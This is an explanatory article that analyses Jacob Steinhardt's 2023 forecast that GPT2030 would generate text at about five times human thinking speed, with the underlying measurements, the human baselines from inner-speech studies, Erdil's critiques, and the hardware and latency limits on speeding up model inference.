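# Steinhardt's GPT-2030 estimate of how fast AI models think compared with people

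## What did Steinhardt estimate, and how did he calculate it?

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecasts what large language models will be like in 2030. These models, the successors of the ones behind ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. He posted the forecast on his blog, Bounded Regret, on June 7, 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Steinhardt was then an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and Schmidt Sciences' 2023 profile, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists forecasting developments in machine learning among his research subjects. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, he is now an associate professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, an AI research organisation he co-founded.

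GPT-4 surprised many people, and Steinhardt attributed this to how they made predictions. They looked at the best current system and added whatever improvement felt reasonable, which he called zeroth-order forecasting. He proposed first-order forecasting instead, which means measuring how fast something has improved, projecting that rate forward, and then considering what might slow it down or speed it up. He used this method to project the abilities, computing resources and speed of a hypothetical large model in 2030, which he named GPT2030.

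Steinhardt's median forecast was that GPT2030 would produce words at 5 times the rate at which people think, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times (the 25th to 75th percentiles). He added in a footnote that the range is probably too narrow, because he had forecast only the main line of development. He also argued that an owner willing to pay five times more per operation could raise the speed from 5 to 125 times the human rate.

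### Tokens, forward passes and two kinds of speed

Language models process text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. A model produces each token by running a forward pass, which Steinhardt defined in an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), as the computation that generates the next token from all the tokens so far. Each new token is added to the input for the next pass, so an ordinary model cannot start on the tenth token of an answer until it has the ninth, however many chips it runs on.

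"Speed" can mean either serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is the number of tokens that one copy of a model produces per second or minute. Throughput is the total number of tokens that a given set of chips produces in that time, across all copies and users. If a data centre runs 1,000 forward passes at once and each takes one second, its throughput is 1,000 tokens per second, but every user still waits one second for each token.

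Operators usually care about throughput because it determines their costs. A chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from memory for each pass, but one reading can serve many users at once. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* Steinhardt gives an example on an A100, an NVIDIA chip common at the time. A small stack of matrix multiplications takes about 330 microseconds for one input and about 400 for a batch of 256, so batching multiplies throughput by roughly 200 while each user waits only a fifth longer. The comparison with human thought is based only on serial speed.

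### The measurements of April 2023

Steinhardt took his figure for the speed of human verbal thought, 380 words per minute, from a study by Korba. He converted it to tokens using OpenAI's rule of thumb that three words make four tokens. This gives 380 × 4/3 ≈ 507 tokens per minute, which he rounded to 500.

Lev McKinney ran the timings of the models. The task was to count from 1 to n, with n rising in steps of 100 from 100 to 1,900. Since a number can take more than one token, McKinney cut each model off once it had produced n tokens, and recorded the time elapsed. Part of that time has nothing to do with how fast the model writes. As Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes, a model first processes the whole input in parallel and only then generates output tokens one by one. With a commercial service, the trip over the network and any wait in a queue come on top. To separate the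 two, Steinhardt and McKinney fitted a straight line:

time = a + b × n

Here a is the start-up delay and b is the time each additional token takes, so the serial speed is 1/b. For GPT-4, b was about 0.12 seconds. A 1,900-token answer took about 220 seconds longer than a 100-token answer, regardless of the start-up delay.

The table gives the speeds for two OpenAI models and some of the Pythia models, which are open models from the research group EleutherAI that differ mainly in size. The number after each Pythia name is the model's parameter count, in millions (m) or billions (b). The last two columns convert the speeds using a ratio of four tokens to three words.

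| Model | Tokens per minute | Words per minute | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 493 | 370 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,641 | 1,231 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-12b | 1,801 | 1,351 | 3.6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 2,659 | 1,994 | 5.2 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 7,040 | 5,280 | 14 |
| Pythia-70m | 31,809 | 23,857 | 63 |

GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, therefore generated text at almost exactly the human rate. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo was about three times as fast.

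The Pythia speeds come from a single A100 with off-the-shelf software, and they fall well short of what the chip could do. Steinhardt mentions that NVIDIA had reported about 80 tokens per second, or 4,800 per minute, for a model comparable to Pythia-6.9b. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) implies a rough ceiling, because on one chip a forward pass takes at least as long as reading every parameter from memory. Pythia-12b has 12 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 24 gigabytes, and an A100 reads between 1.5 and 2 terabytes per second depending on the version. That allows at most 65 to 85 tokens per second, compared with the 30 that McKinney measured. Steinhardt guessed that further optimisation could double the speed of Pythia-12b, which looks safe on these numbers.

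### From 2023 to 2030

How does one get from these figures to a forecast for 2030? Steinhardt set out forces that pull in opposite directions.

Within the Pythia family, making a model k times larger cut its speed by a factor of about k^0.6, so a model ten times larger ran about four times slower. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them, because engineers can split a wide layer across several chips, but the layers have to run one after another. The slowdown may also be steeper for very large models than the Pythia figures suggest. In Erdil's formula, the time needed to read a model's parameters grows in direct proportion to its size. Pythia-70m needs less than a tenth of a millisecond to read its parameters but took almost two milliseconds per token, so other overheads must take up most of the time in small models and make the measured slowdown less steep. Epoch AI later found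 a similar pattern in commercial models. Among those with the best available trade-offs between accuracy and running time, halving the error rate typically makes a model 2 to 6 times slower.

Better chips and better software, on the other hand, would make models faster. Steinhardt lists early exiting, in which a model skips its later layers when the next token is easy, and sparse attention, in which it uses only some of the earlier tokens. He also thought that spreading one model over many chips could still add a good deal of speed. Companies had a commercial reason to pursue this, since customers want a model that writes at least as fast as they can read. In the week before he published, GPT-4 had already reached about 12 tokens per second, or 540 words per minute, according to data that Fabien Roger was collecting, up from 370 words per minute in April.

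After more than ten hours studying data on model sizes and chip designs, Steinhardt wrote, "I mostly concluded that I am very uncertain" about how these forces would play out. With no formula to combine them, he settled on 5 times as a judgement about demand, because that is "roughly where there would be diminishing practical benefits to further increases".

This differs considerably from the first-order forecasting he began with. He did extrapolate for other properties of GPT2030. For example, he based his estimate of how many copies an organisation could run on a projected 33,000-fold rise in training compute over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For speed, he had data from only one month, so he had no trend to extend.

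Steinhardt's post contains enough information for a rough extrapolation from hardware trends. Under the scaling law he used, 33,000 times the compute implies a model about 45 times the size of GPT-3. By the Pythia slope, such a model would run about ten times slower on the same hardware. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's chips, which limits serial speed when a model sits on a single chip, rose a little more than fourfold between 2016 and 2022. At that pace it would rise roughly another sixfold by 2030, offsetting most of the slowdown from the larger model. This calculation is crude, and it extends a slope from models of at most 12 billion parameters into the trillions. Still, it suggests that hardware trends alone would not have taken GPT-4 from human speed to 5 times human speed. The rest of the speedup had to come from software, from spreading models over more chips, or from developers choosing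 smaller models.

The argument from demand is also incomplete, because it applies only to text that someone reads as it appears. Five times the human rate is 1,900 words per minute, about six times a skilled reader's 300, so more speed would be of little use to that reader. But a model may also write for other software, or produce reasoning tokens, which it generates while working on a problem and which OpenAI does not show as answer text. In those cases the user is waiting for the end result, and a tenfold speed-up is about as useful at 1,900 words per minute as at 190.

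The median forecast is 2,500 tokens per minute, or about 42 tokens per second, the unit that model providers quote. The range of 0.5 to 20 times human speed is about 4 to 167 tokens per second.

### How firm are the measured speeds?

Counting is an odd choice of test because almost no text is easier to predict. Predictability doesn't affect the speed of a model that runs one full forward pass per token, since each pass takes the same time however obvious the next token is. But it does affect speed under speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, because more drafted tokens are accepted when the text is predictable. If OpenAI was already using a similar technique in April 2023, the test overstated the speed of its models on ordinary prose. The post does not settle whether it was. The runs were also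 short, under 2,000 tokens, and *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* notes that attention, the step in which a model consults earlier tokens, can become the bottleneck when the text is long.

A larger difficulty is that a model's speed on a commercial service varies, partly because customers share the chips. According to an answer on the support site of Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tokens per second can fall as demand rises. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is gpt-4o-2024-11-20 recently just became slower?*, one customer complained that requests had been taking twice as long for two days. Another timed three versions of GPT-4o and got 82, 40 and 65 tokens per second. In a speed test in a second thread, *Inference speed of different models*, GPT-4.1 varied between 57 and 81 tokens per second from run to run, and GPT-4.1-mini, sold as the lighter model, was slower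 on average than GPT-4.1.

A model's speed also changes in the months after its release. A commenter on Steinhardt's post, again using Roger's data, reported that GPT-4-1106-preview, a version from November 2023, slowed from about 3,000 tokens per minute when new to about 1,200 later. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 fell from about 6,000 to 3,000. The commenter took this to be the usual pattern, which would make sense if new models start out with few users, although the original GPT-4 had sped up between April and June. Measured against 500 tokens per minute for a human, GPT-4-1106-preview fell from 6 times human speed to 2.4 times, from above Steinhardt's 2030 median of 5 to below it. A single measurement can easily be off by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a forecast whose range spans a factor of 40 but too imprecise for a close comparison with the median.

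Steinhardt distrusted only one of his inputs, the conversion from words to tokens. He used a ratio of 4 tokens to 3 words because it was the main figure he could find, but he thought it too optimistic and considered 3:2, or even 2:1, more realistic. With more tokens per word, the human rate of 380 words per minute converts to more tokens per minute, so every model looks slower by comparison. At 3:2, the human baseline rises to 570 tokens per minute, GPT-4 drops from 0.97 to 0.86 times human speed, and GPT-3.5-turbo drops from 3.2 to 2.9 times. At 2:1, the baseline is 760, and the two models fall to 0.65 and 2.2 times human speed. To reach 5 times human speed, a model would need 48 tokens per second at 3:2 or 63 at 2:1, instead of 42.

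Later measurements suggest that his concern was unnecessary for ordinary English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports between 1.22 and 1.26 tokens per English word across 11 tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The tokenizer GPT-4 used in 2023 produces 1.23, which would put GPT-4 at 1.05 times the human rate. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) finds 1.3 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a wider range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, or 1.25 to 1.67 tokens per word.

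Unusual words tend to take more tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) sampled 10,000 words at random from a large dictionary database and found 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or more than two tokens per word. Normal text doesn't resemble a random sample from a dictionary, but a page dense with technical terms comes closer, and Steinhardt had expected models to favour complex words.

The ratio can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* has a new tokenizer that turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison measured 1.46 times as many for the model's own standing instructions. At 1.35 times, a model generating the same number of tokens per second as before would produce about a quarter fewer words per second.

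## How fast do people think, and can it be counted in words?

Steinhardt considered five human rates before settling on 380 words per minute. He took three of them, for speaking, reading and listening, from a 2009 review by the psychologists Keith Rayner and Charles Clifton. People speak at about 160 words per minute, with estimates running from 120 to 200. Skilled readers read about 300, usually between 250 and 350. Listeners can follow recordings at twice the normal speed or more, so he put listening at about 400.

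The other two rates are for inner speech, the silent talk many people notice in their heads as they think. Much of it is condensed, so someone leaving the house may think "keys" rather than "I must not forget my keys". Steinhardt calls this "elliptic" thought and puts it at 380 words per minute. When people expand the same thoughts into full sentences, the figure rises to about 4,200 words per minute.

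Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute because most of the five figures lie between 300 and 400. That agreement supports his choice less than it appears to, because the figures for reading and listening measure how fast people take in words, not how fast they produce them. A language model takes in text in parallel, far faster than it writes, so its writing speed is better compared with the rate at which people produce words. The figures for that rate are 160 for speaking and the two for inner speech, which both come from one study.

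### Korba's study of inner speech

Rodney Korba published the study in 1990, although Steinhardt dates it to 2016. Its abstract appears on Curionic's blog, in *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*. Korba had people silently solve verbal problems while he recorded the faint muscle activity that can accompany silent speech. They then reported the condensed words they had used for each problem and expanded them into a full statement of how they had solved it.

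The figure of 4,200 words per minute is therefore the length of the full statement divided by the time the person spent on the problem, not a speed at which anyone spoke, aloud or silently. Someone who thinks for three seconds and then needs 210 words to explain the solution scores 4,200. Some of those words may correspond to nothing in the original thinking, since the person has to explain things they could take for granted while thinking.

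Timing full inner sentences gives a much lower rate. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 young adults to produce the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and to time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, a difference the researchers attributed to the time it takes to move the lips and tongue. They warned that self-timing needs checking against physical measurements, but an error would have to be enormous to explain the gap between a rate near 160 and Korba's 4,200. Korba's figure is better understood as an estimate of how many words it would take to express the content of a few seconds of thought.

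His smaller number has some physical support, because muscle activity rose with the number of condensed words that people reported. But the link was stronger when they solved simple problems quickly, so the count is least reliable for hard problems, where a comparison with AI matters most. A rate from quick problem-solving also doesn't show what pace people keep up over a working day, whereas a model can hold its pace for as long as it runs.

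### What the choice of baseline changes

The next table compares the forecast of 1,900 words per minute (range 190 to 7,600) with each of the five rates. The last column makes the same comparison for the sped-up version of GPT2030, at 47,500 words per minute.

| Human baseline | Words per minute | Median forecast, as a multiple | Range | With extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 12 | 1.2 to 48 | 297 |
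| Reading | 300 | 6.3 | 0.6 to 25 | 158 |
| Listening | 400 | 4.8 | 0.5 to 19 | 119 |
| Condensed inner speech | 380 | 5 | 0.5 to 20 | 125 |
| Expanded inner speech (Korba) | 4,200 | 0.45 | 0.05 to 1.8 | 11 |

The highest baseline for human thinking speed is 26 times the lowest. Steinhardt's range doesn't include this uncertainty, because it varies only the speed of the models and keeps the human rate at 380 words per minute. If Korba's expanded figure is used as the baseline instead, the median forecast is that models will think at less than half human speed.

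Steinhardt also uses the baseline to estimate how much work GPT2030 could do. He projected that the organisation that trained it would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, which he took to be 500 tokens per minute. With the speaking rate as human speed, the estimate becomes 4.3 million years, and with the expanded rate it becomes about 160,000.

Steinhardt concedes that words per minute is not a like-for-like measure, and he gives two reasons, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. A model producing text is writing as well as thinking, and sometimes it writes code or arguments with references that would take a person much longer to produce than to think through. This makes 380 words per minute too demanding a standard. But the models of 2023 were verbose, so each of their words conveyed less than a human word. Steinhardt thought that developers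 could train the verbosity away, but he was unsure whether models could ever be as concise as condensed thought.

Korba's subjects needed about 11 words of full explanation for each condensed word. If a model had to write all 11 words to make the same progress, it would think at only 5/11, or 0.45 times, a person's speed, despite producing five times as many words per minute (last row of the table). If it needed only twice as many words as a person, it would still be 2.5 times as fast. The comparison depends on how many words a model needs for a given piece of thinking, which can't be learned from the human studies.

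### Do people think in words?

Counting words makes sense only if people think mostly in words. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes a way to find out how often they do. Volunteers carry a beeper that sounds at random moments, about six times on a sampling day. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and researchers interview them about it within 24 hours. The volunteers repeat this over several days because most people are poor at such reports at first. In a typical first interview, a participant reports "saying" something to herself but, after a few questions, no longer knows whether there were any words.

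Inner speech occurred in many of the sampled moments but not all, and some people had it far more often than others. Hurlburt and colleagues think that studies without this training overstate how common it is, and they also distrust inner speech prompted by an experimenter. Korba gave people problems and afterwards asked them for the words they had used. If his subjects over-reported, 380 words per minute is too high. If they did some of their thinking without words, even an accurate count would miss that part.

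The wording of inner speech varies as well. According to the entry on inner speech in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, an influential theory holds that children first talk aloud to themselves as they work on a problem, then gradually learn to do this silently. The talk tends to become shorter in the process. Two people could go through the same reasoning at the same pace and have very different word counts, because one thinks in fragments and the other in whole sentences.

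Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) tested whether people who report little inner speech perform differently. They recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about their inner experience. The low scorers did worse on tasks that depend on the sound of words. They recalled an average of 3.7 out of five unrelated words in the right place, against 4.2 for the high scorers. When shown pictures of objects whose names rhyme and have similar spellings, such as a bone and a cone, they recognised the rhyme 84 percent of the time, against 92 percent. The gap disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during these two tasks.

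In arithmetic, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. Participants saw a series of numbers and had to add 3 to one, subtract 3 from the next and so on, remembering for themselves which operation came next. Both groups took about 2.7 seconds per problem and got well over 90 percent right. At 380 words per minute, that is enough time for 17 words, yet one group was made up of people who rarely notice any words in their heads.

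This is only modest evidence that people can reason well without inner speech. Adding and subtracting 3 requires little reasoning, and with fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (Lind, 2025) adds that the results don't show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. According to the OECS entry, some people probably do, but current methods are unlikely to identify them. For a comparison of speeds, it is enough that people vary widely in how much inner speech they have and that those with less are no slower on some tasks.

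### Speed and quality

Words are a doubtful unit for measuring how fast models think, too. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) mainly disputes the cruder argument that AI must think millions of times faster than people because chips run at about a billion cycles per second while neurons fire at most about a hundred times per second. But he also rejects token speed as a measure of thought, because developers can trade quality for speed. A model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, and a program that picked tokens at random would be faster than any useful model. Judged by output speed alone, he argues, a calculator would think faster than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but Erdil considers GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task.

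Steinhardt proposes comparing total computation instead of words. He estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and that a leading model of the time used 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A computer with the brain's capacity could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 8 tokens per second, which matched human speed when counted in words but was between a hundredth and a thousandth of this brain-equivalent rate.

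The same method gives an estimate for GPT2030. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so GPT2030, at about 45 times the size, would use roughly 1.6 × 10^13. At the median forecast of 42 tokens per second, one copy would perform about 6.6 × 10^14 operations per second, or two-thirds of the figure for the brain. By this measure, GPT2030 would think slightly more slowly than a person.

Total computation does not measure how soon an answer arrives, and a customer might prefer one answer today to a thousand next month. A commenter on Erdil's post similarly argued that research speeds up more when each chain of reasoning finishes sooner than when more chains run in parallel. Another commenter objected that the estimate for the brain counts activity inside it, while a chip's rating counts the results it delivers, and that a computer might reach the same conclusions as a brain with far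 fewer operations.

Other commenters preferred to compare times on tasks that both people and models can do. Speed can't be compared on a problem that one of them cannot solve, and the most informative comparison is on the hardest problems that both can solve. By that standard, one commenter estimated that the language models of early 2024 worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil replied that this shows only that AI is faster at a particular range of tasks. He said people want a general notion of thinking speed because they use it to argue that AI will speed up history, and being faster at some tasks is not enough to support that argument.

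A bolder reply was that whenever AI has managed to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil thought this was close to circular, because people tend not to say that AI can do something until it beats the best humans at it. His counterexample was chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers were much weaker, and Erdil argued that they would have needed orders of magnitude more time to think than top players to match them.

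One commenter doubted even that, because programs of that era ran short of memory and strong players gained more from extra time than programs did, since they chose better which lines to examine. Another pointed out that Erdil meant to give extra time only to the program. The example then holds, but it is less interesting, because almost any exhaustive search would play superhuman chess given enough time. The slow phase also didn't last. Erdil saw some truth in the weaker claim that AI quickly goes from much slower than people to much faster once it gets near their level.

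Steinhardt's position is close to the task-based one. He describes GPT2030 as a "sped-up worker" and not a "sped-up human", because it would fail at some things that people find easy and master others that they find hard. In a footnote, he proposes a test that needs no word count, in which GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego are given five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50 percent chance that GPT2030 would solve more of them than the median faculty member and take less than the median time on those it solved. Verbosity and wordless thought would not affect the result, and fast but wrong proofs would not count, but the test would measure speed only at proving theorems.

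## Can a model be made 25 times faster for 5 times the cost?

The forecast of 5 times human speed is for a model run at maximum throughput. Steinhardt's higher figure of 125 times comes from a rule he derived in his 2022 post on forward passes. An owner who cuts throughput by a factor of k can make one copy k² times faster, so with k = 5 each token costs 5 times as much and is generated 25 times faster.

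### How tiling speeds up a forward pass

A forward pass is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications, about two per layer. These must run in sequence, but several chips can share one multiplication through tiling. The operator cuts the matrix into square blocks, gives each chip one block, and adds up the partial results. In Steinhardt's example, one A100 takes 25 microseconds to multiply a matrix 4,096 numbers wide by a batch of 256 inputs. Four A100s, each holding a block 2,048 wide, take about 6 microseconds.

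Tiling costs almost nothing while the blocks are large enough to keep every chip busy. Suppose each block is m numbers wide and the batch has b inputs. For each multiplication, a chip performs 2m²b arithmetic operations, moves 2m² + 4mb bytes to and from its memory, and exchanges 4mb bytes with other chips. As m and b fall, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data, so below a certain size the chip spends part of its time waiting. That size is roughly R, the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. With blocks and batches of size R, each chip has about R³ operations to do per multiplication. Leaving out constant factors, a whole pass takes

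time = L × R³ / C

where L is the number of multiplications in sequence and C is the number of operations a chip performs per second. The width of the model doesn't appear in the formula, because a wider model can use more chips.

The k² rule applies below size R. If blocks and batches both become k times smaller, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do but only k² times less data to move. Data movement now limits the speed, so the multiplication finishes k² times sooner and the chip uses only 1/k of its arithmetic capacity. With k = 2, blocks half as wide need four times as many chips, and each group of chips serves half as many users, so one fast copy uses as many chips as eight ordinary copies. It runs four times as fast, so each token costs twice as much.

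Steinhardt assumed that batching helps every important operation, and that the only limits are arithmetic, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth. He acknowledged that the first assumption is somewhat false for attention, because chips have to read each user's earlier tokens separately. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose parameters take up 244 gigabytes. For each new token, the chips must read another 36 gigabytes for every user with 100,000 tokens of text, so with more than seven such users they spend longer reading the users' texts than the parameters.

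The second assumption leaves out delay, the fixed time an operation or message takes no matter how little data it involves. Steinhardt noted that delay would eventually limit speed, but he ignored it when deriving the rule.

### The A100 example

For a cluster of A100s, Steinhardt assumed 312 trillion operations per second and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each chip, eight chips per machine, and a network that carries 2 terabytes per second to and from each machine. With the constants included, his formula gives 1.2 microseconds per matrix multiplication. He raised this to 4 or 5 microseconds because real systems reach only 30 to 50 percent of peak speed and latency adds about 1.5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, does 160 of these multiplications in sequence, so a pass through the model would take about 0.7 milliseconds.

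That is about 1,400 tokens per second, or 170 times the human rate, before giving up any throughput under the k² rule. Steinhardt attributed part of the gap between this and GPT-4's 8 tokens per second to companies not yet tiling across so many chips, since doing so doesn't help with training and slightly lowers throughput. He calculated that GPT-3's main multiplication could run on 576 A100s, and guessed that this would make the model at least 30 times faster than on a single eight-chip machine.

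The example also depends on a very fast network. The hardware table in Steinhardt's forecast lists about 0.4 terabytes per second for the A100, a fifth of what he assumed here. At that speed, the same formula gives 21 microseconds per multiplication and about 300 tokens per second, even with perfect utilisation and no delay.

### How many copies could run at 125 times human speed?

Steinhardt projected that 1.8 million copies, each running at 5 times human speed, could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. The version of his forecast on the Alignment Forum adds that the owner could instead run 360,000 copies, a fifth as many, at 125 times human speed, and each would do a year's work in 3 days. This can't be right, because the faster copies would together do five times as much work per day on the same chips, even though running them faster uses the chips less efficiently.

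Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modelled how AI could speed up its own development, spotted the mistake. A commenter passed it on, and Steinhardt replied that he had corrected the post. Under Steinhardt's rule, one fast copy replaces k³ ordinary ones, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400. Each would still do a year's work in about 3 days, but together they would do a fifth as much work per day as the original 1.8 million. The correction doesn't change the 125-times speed figure, but it leaves 25 times fewer copies than the forum version gives.

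### How delay limits the speed-up

At 125 times human speed, a model produces about 1,040 tokens per second, or one every 0.96 milliseconds. Each token requires 160 to 200 matrix multiplications in sequence, so each multiplication has 5 to 6 microseconds. According to Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small, because setting up the operation and fetching data take time. That leaves at most 1.5 microseconds for the useful work and for exchanging results with other chips.

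Erdil's own estimate in that post is only 50 tokens per second, because he requires the chips to be well used. If an operation lasts 6 microseconds and 4.5 are overhead, the chip wastes three-quarters of its time. Erdil finds that a multiplication must last about 100 microseconds before an A100 comes close to its advertised speed, and 200 of these take 20 milliseconds. Steinhardt's formula has no fixed overhead, so in his calculation a chip can be fully busy during a multiplication that lasts 1.2 microseconds.

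Erdil's 50 tokens per second is 6 times the human rate, close to Steinhardt's median for 2030. Applying the k² rule to that speed with k = 5 would cut each multiplication from 100 microseconds to 4, below the A100's minimum. The rule therefore stops holding before the speedup reaches 25-fold, even ignoring the time chips need to communicate.

A commenter who works on AI chips objected that hardware could avoid these delays by giving every parameter its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the A100's successor, but the commenter thought the model could run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that signals could not cross so much silicon fast enough, even at the speed of light. The commenter proposed dividing the work among thousands of smaller chips, but agreed that nobody would build such a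 machine, because slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon.

### What speed costs when delay counts

In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil asks why companies don't serve models much faster if Steinhardt's rule is correct. His answer is that the chips have to combine their partial results after every multiplication, which takes longer the more chips there are. In the simplest version of his model that includes this delay,

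time per token = 2 × L × h × (√N − 1) + P / (N × M)

L is again the number of multiplications in sequence, although Erdil counts four per layer. N is the number of chips, h is the delay for a message between neighbouring chips (about 1 microsecond), P is the size of the model in bytes, and M is the memory bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips reduces the second term, the time needed to read the parameters, but increases the first. Beyond a certain number, paying for more chips makes the model slower.

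GPT-3 runs fastest on 42 H100s. Communication then takes about 4.2 milliseconds per token and reading the parameters takes about 2.5, so the model produces 148 tokens per second, or 18 times the human rate. In Erdil's model, the maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size. GPT2030, at about 45 times the size of GPT-3, would reach 22 tokens per second on the same chips, or 2.6 times human speed. Better hardware, speculative decoding or a design that uses only part of the model for each token could raise that speed, but it is far below 1,040 tokens per second.

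The number of chips that Steinhardt's rule requires shows the same problem. With k = 5, GPT-3's main multiplication would run on more than 14,000 chips, 25 times the 576 in his example. One exchange of results among that many H100s takes about 60 microseconds by the formula in Erdil's full model, which assumes eight chips per machine, but only 5 or 6 microseconds are available at 125 times human speed.

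The full model also includes limits on network bandwidth, 4 microseconds to start each operation, and at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange. In a model with 80 layers, these two delays alone add 3.5 milliseconds to each pass, so adding more H100s could not raise the speed above about 290 passes per second. The next table gives Erdil's results for five models on H100s with speculative decoding, assuming the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafted tokens. "Best value" is the speed he expects providers to choose if their customers care strongly about speed. The GPT-4 row relies on an outside report because OpenAI has not published the model's design.

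| Model | Best value, tokens per second | Maximum, tokens per second | Maximum, multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 199 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 189 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 122 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 106 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 215 | 26 |

None of these models can run more than about twice as fast as its best-value speed, and the last part of that gain is extremely expensive. At its best-value speed, GPT-4 runs on 100 chips, serves 213 users at once and costs $4.53 per million tokens. At its maximum speed, it uses 460 chips to serve a single user, which costs about $2,400 per million tokens at Erdil's price of $2 per chip per hour. That is more than 500 times the cost for 1.7 times the speed. A provider could pay far less by stopping slightly short of the maximum, but Steinhardt's rule would put the extra cost of the full speedup at only 30 percent.

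Providers' behaviour also fits Erdil's account better than the k² rule. To match the speeds and prices on the market in 2024, he had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Providers would then speed up until another 1 percent of speed added 3 percent to the cost. Under the k² rule, another 1 percent of speed always adds about 0.5 percent to the cost, so they would have no reason to stop speeding up.

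### Do newer chips help?

Steinhardt knew that newer chips might leave less room for tiling. Higher memory bandwidth (M) speeds up a model on a single chip, but with as much tiling as full utilisation allows, the number of passes per second is proportional to M³/C². Faster arithmetic (C) lowers that number, because a faster chip needs larger blocks to stay fully utilised. The table shows his figures for recent NVIDIA chips, with a corrected row for the H100.

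| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | M³/C², millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.90 | 47 |
| A100 40GB (2020) | 312 | 1.56 | 39 |
| A100 80GB (2020) | 312 | 2.04 | 87 |
| H100 (2022), Steinhardt's figures | 2,000 | 3.07 | 7.2 |
| H100 (2022), corrected | 1,000 | 3.07 | 29 |

Steinhardt's H100 row is not comparable with the others. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2024) lists the 2,000 trillion operations as a speed "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix, and states that the speed without sparsity is half that. The A100's 312 trillion is without sparsity. When both speeds are measured without sparsity, the H100's M³/C² is a third of the larger A100's, not a twelfth. Steinhardt concluded that M³/C² "has tended to decrease", but there is no clear trend without the mistaken entry. To keep M³/C² steady, a chip with twice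 the arithmetic speed needs about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth.

Delay makes these differences less important. In Steinhardt's formula, speed rises with the cube of memory bandwidth, but in Erdil's simple model, the maximum speed of a large model rises with roughly the cube root, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model only about a quarter faster. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 105 tokens per second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, a gain of 45 percent over two generations. Faster communication between chips would increase serial speed more than faster memory would.

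### What do companies charge for speed?

AI companies now sell faster output from the same model at a higher price. By the k² rule, 2.5 times the speed should cost about 1.6 times as much. But when Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison (2026), in *Claude*, put the price at six times the normal rate for 2.5 times the speed, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic recommended the fast mode for work such as live debugging and the standard mode for long autonomous runs. A sped-up AI worker would save the most time on those long runs.

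Fast modes soon became cheaper. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which is twice the standard price of Opus 4.6. The speed-up is still at most 2.5 times. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at $40, with a target of more than 80 tokens per second, or almost 10 times the human rate. Steinhardt's estimate implies that running a model 2.5 times faster would multiply the price by 1.6, and a doubled price is much closer to that than the original sixfold price was.

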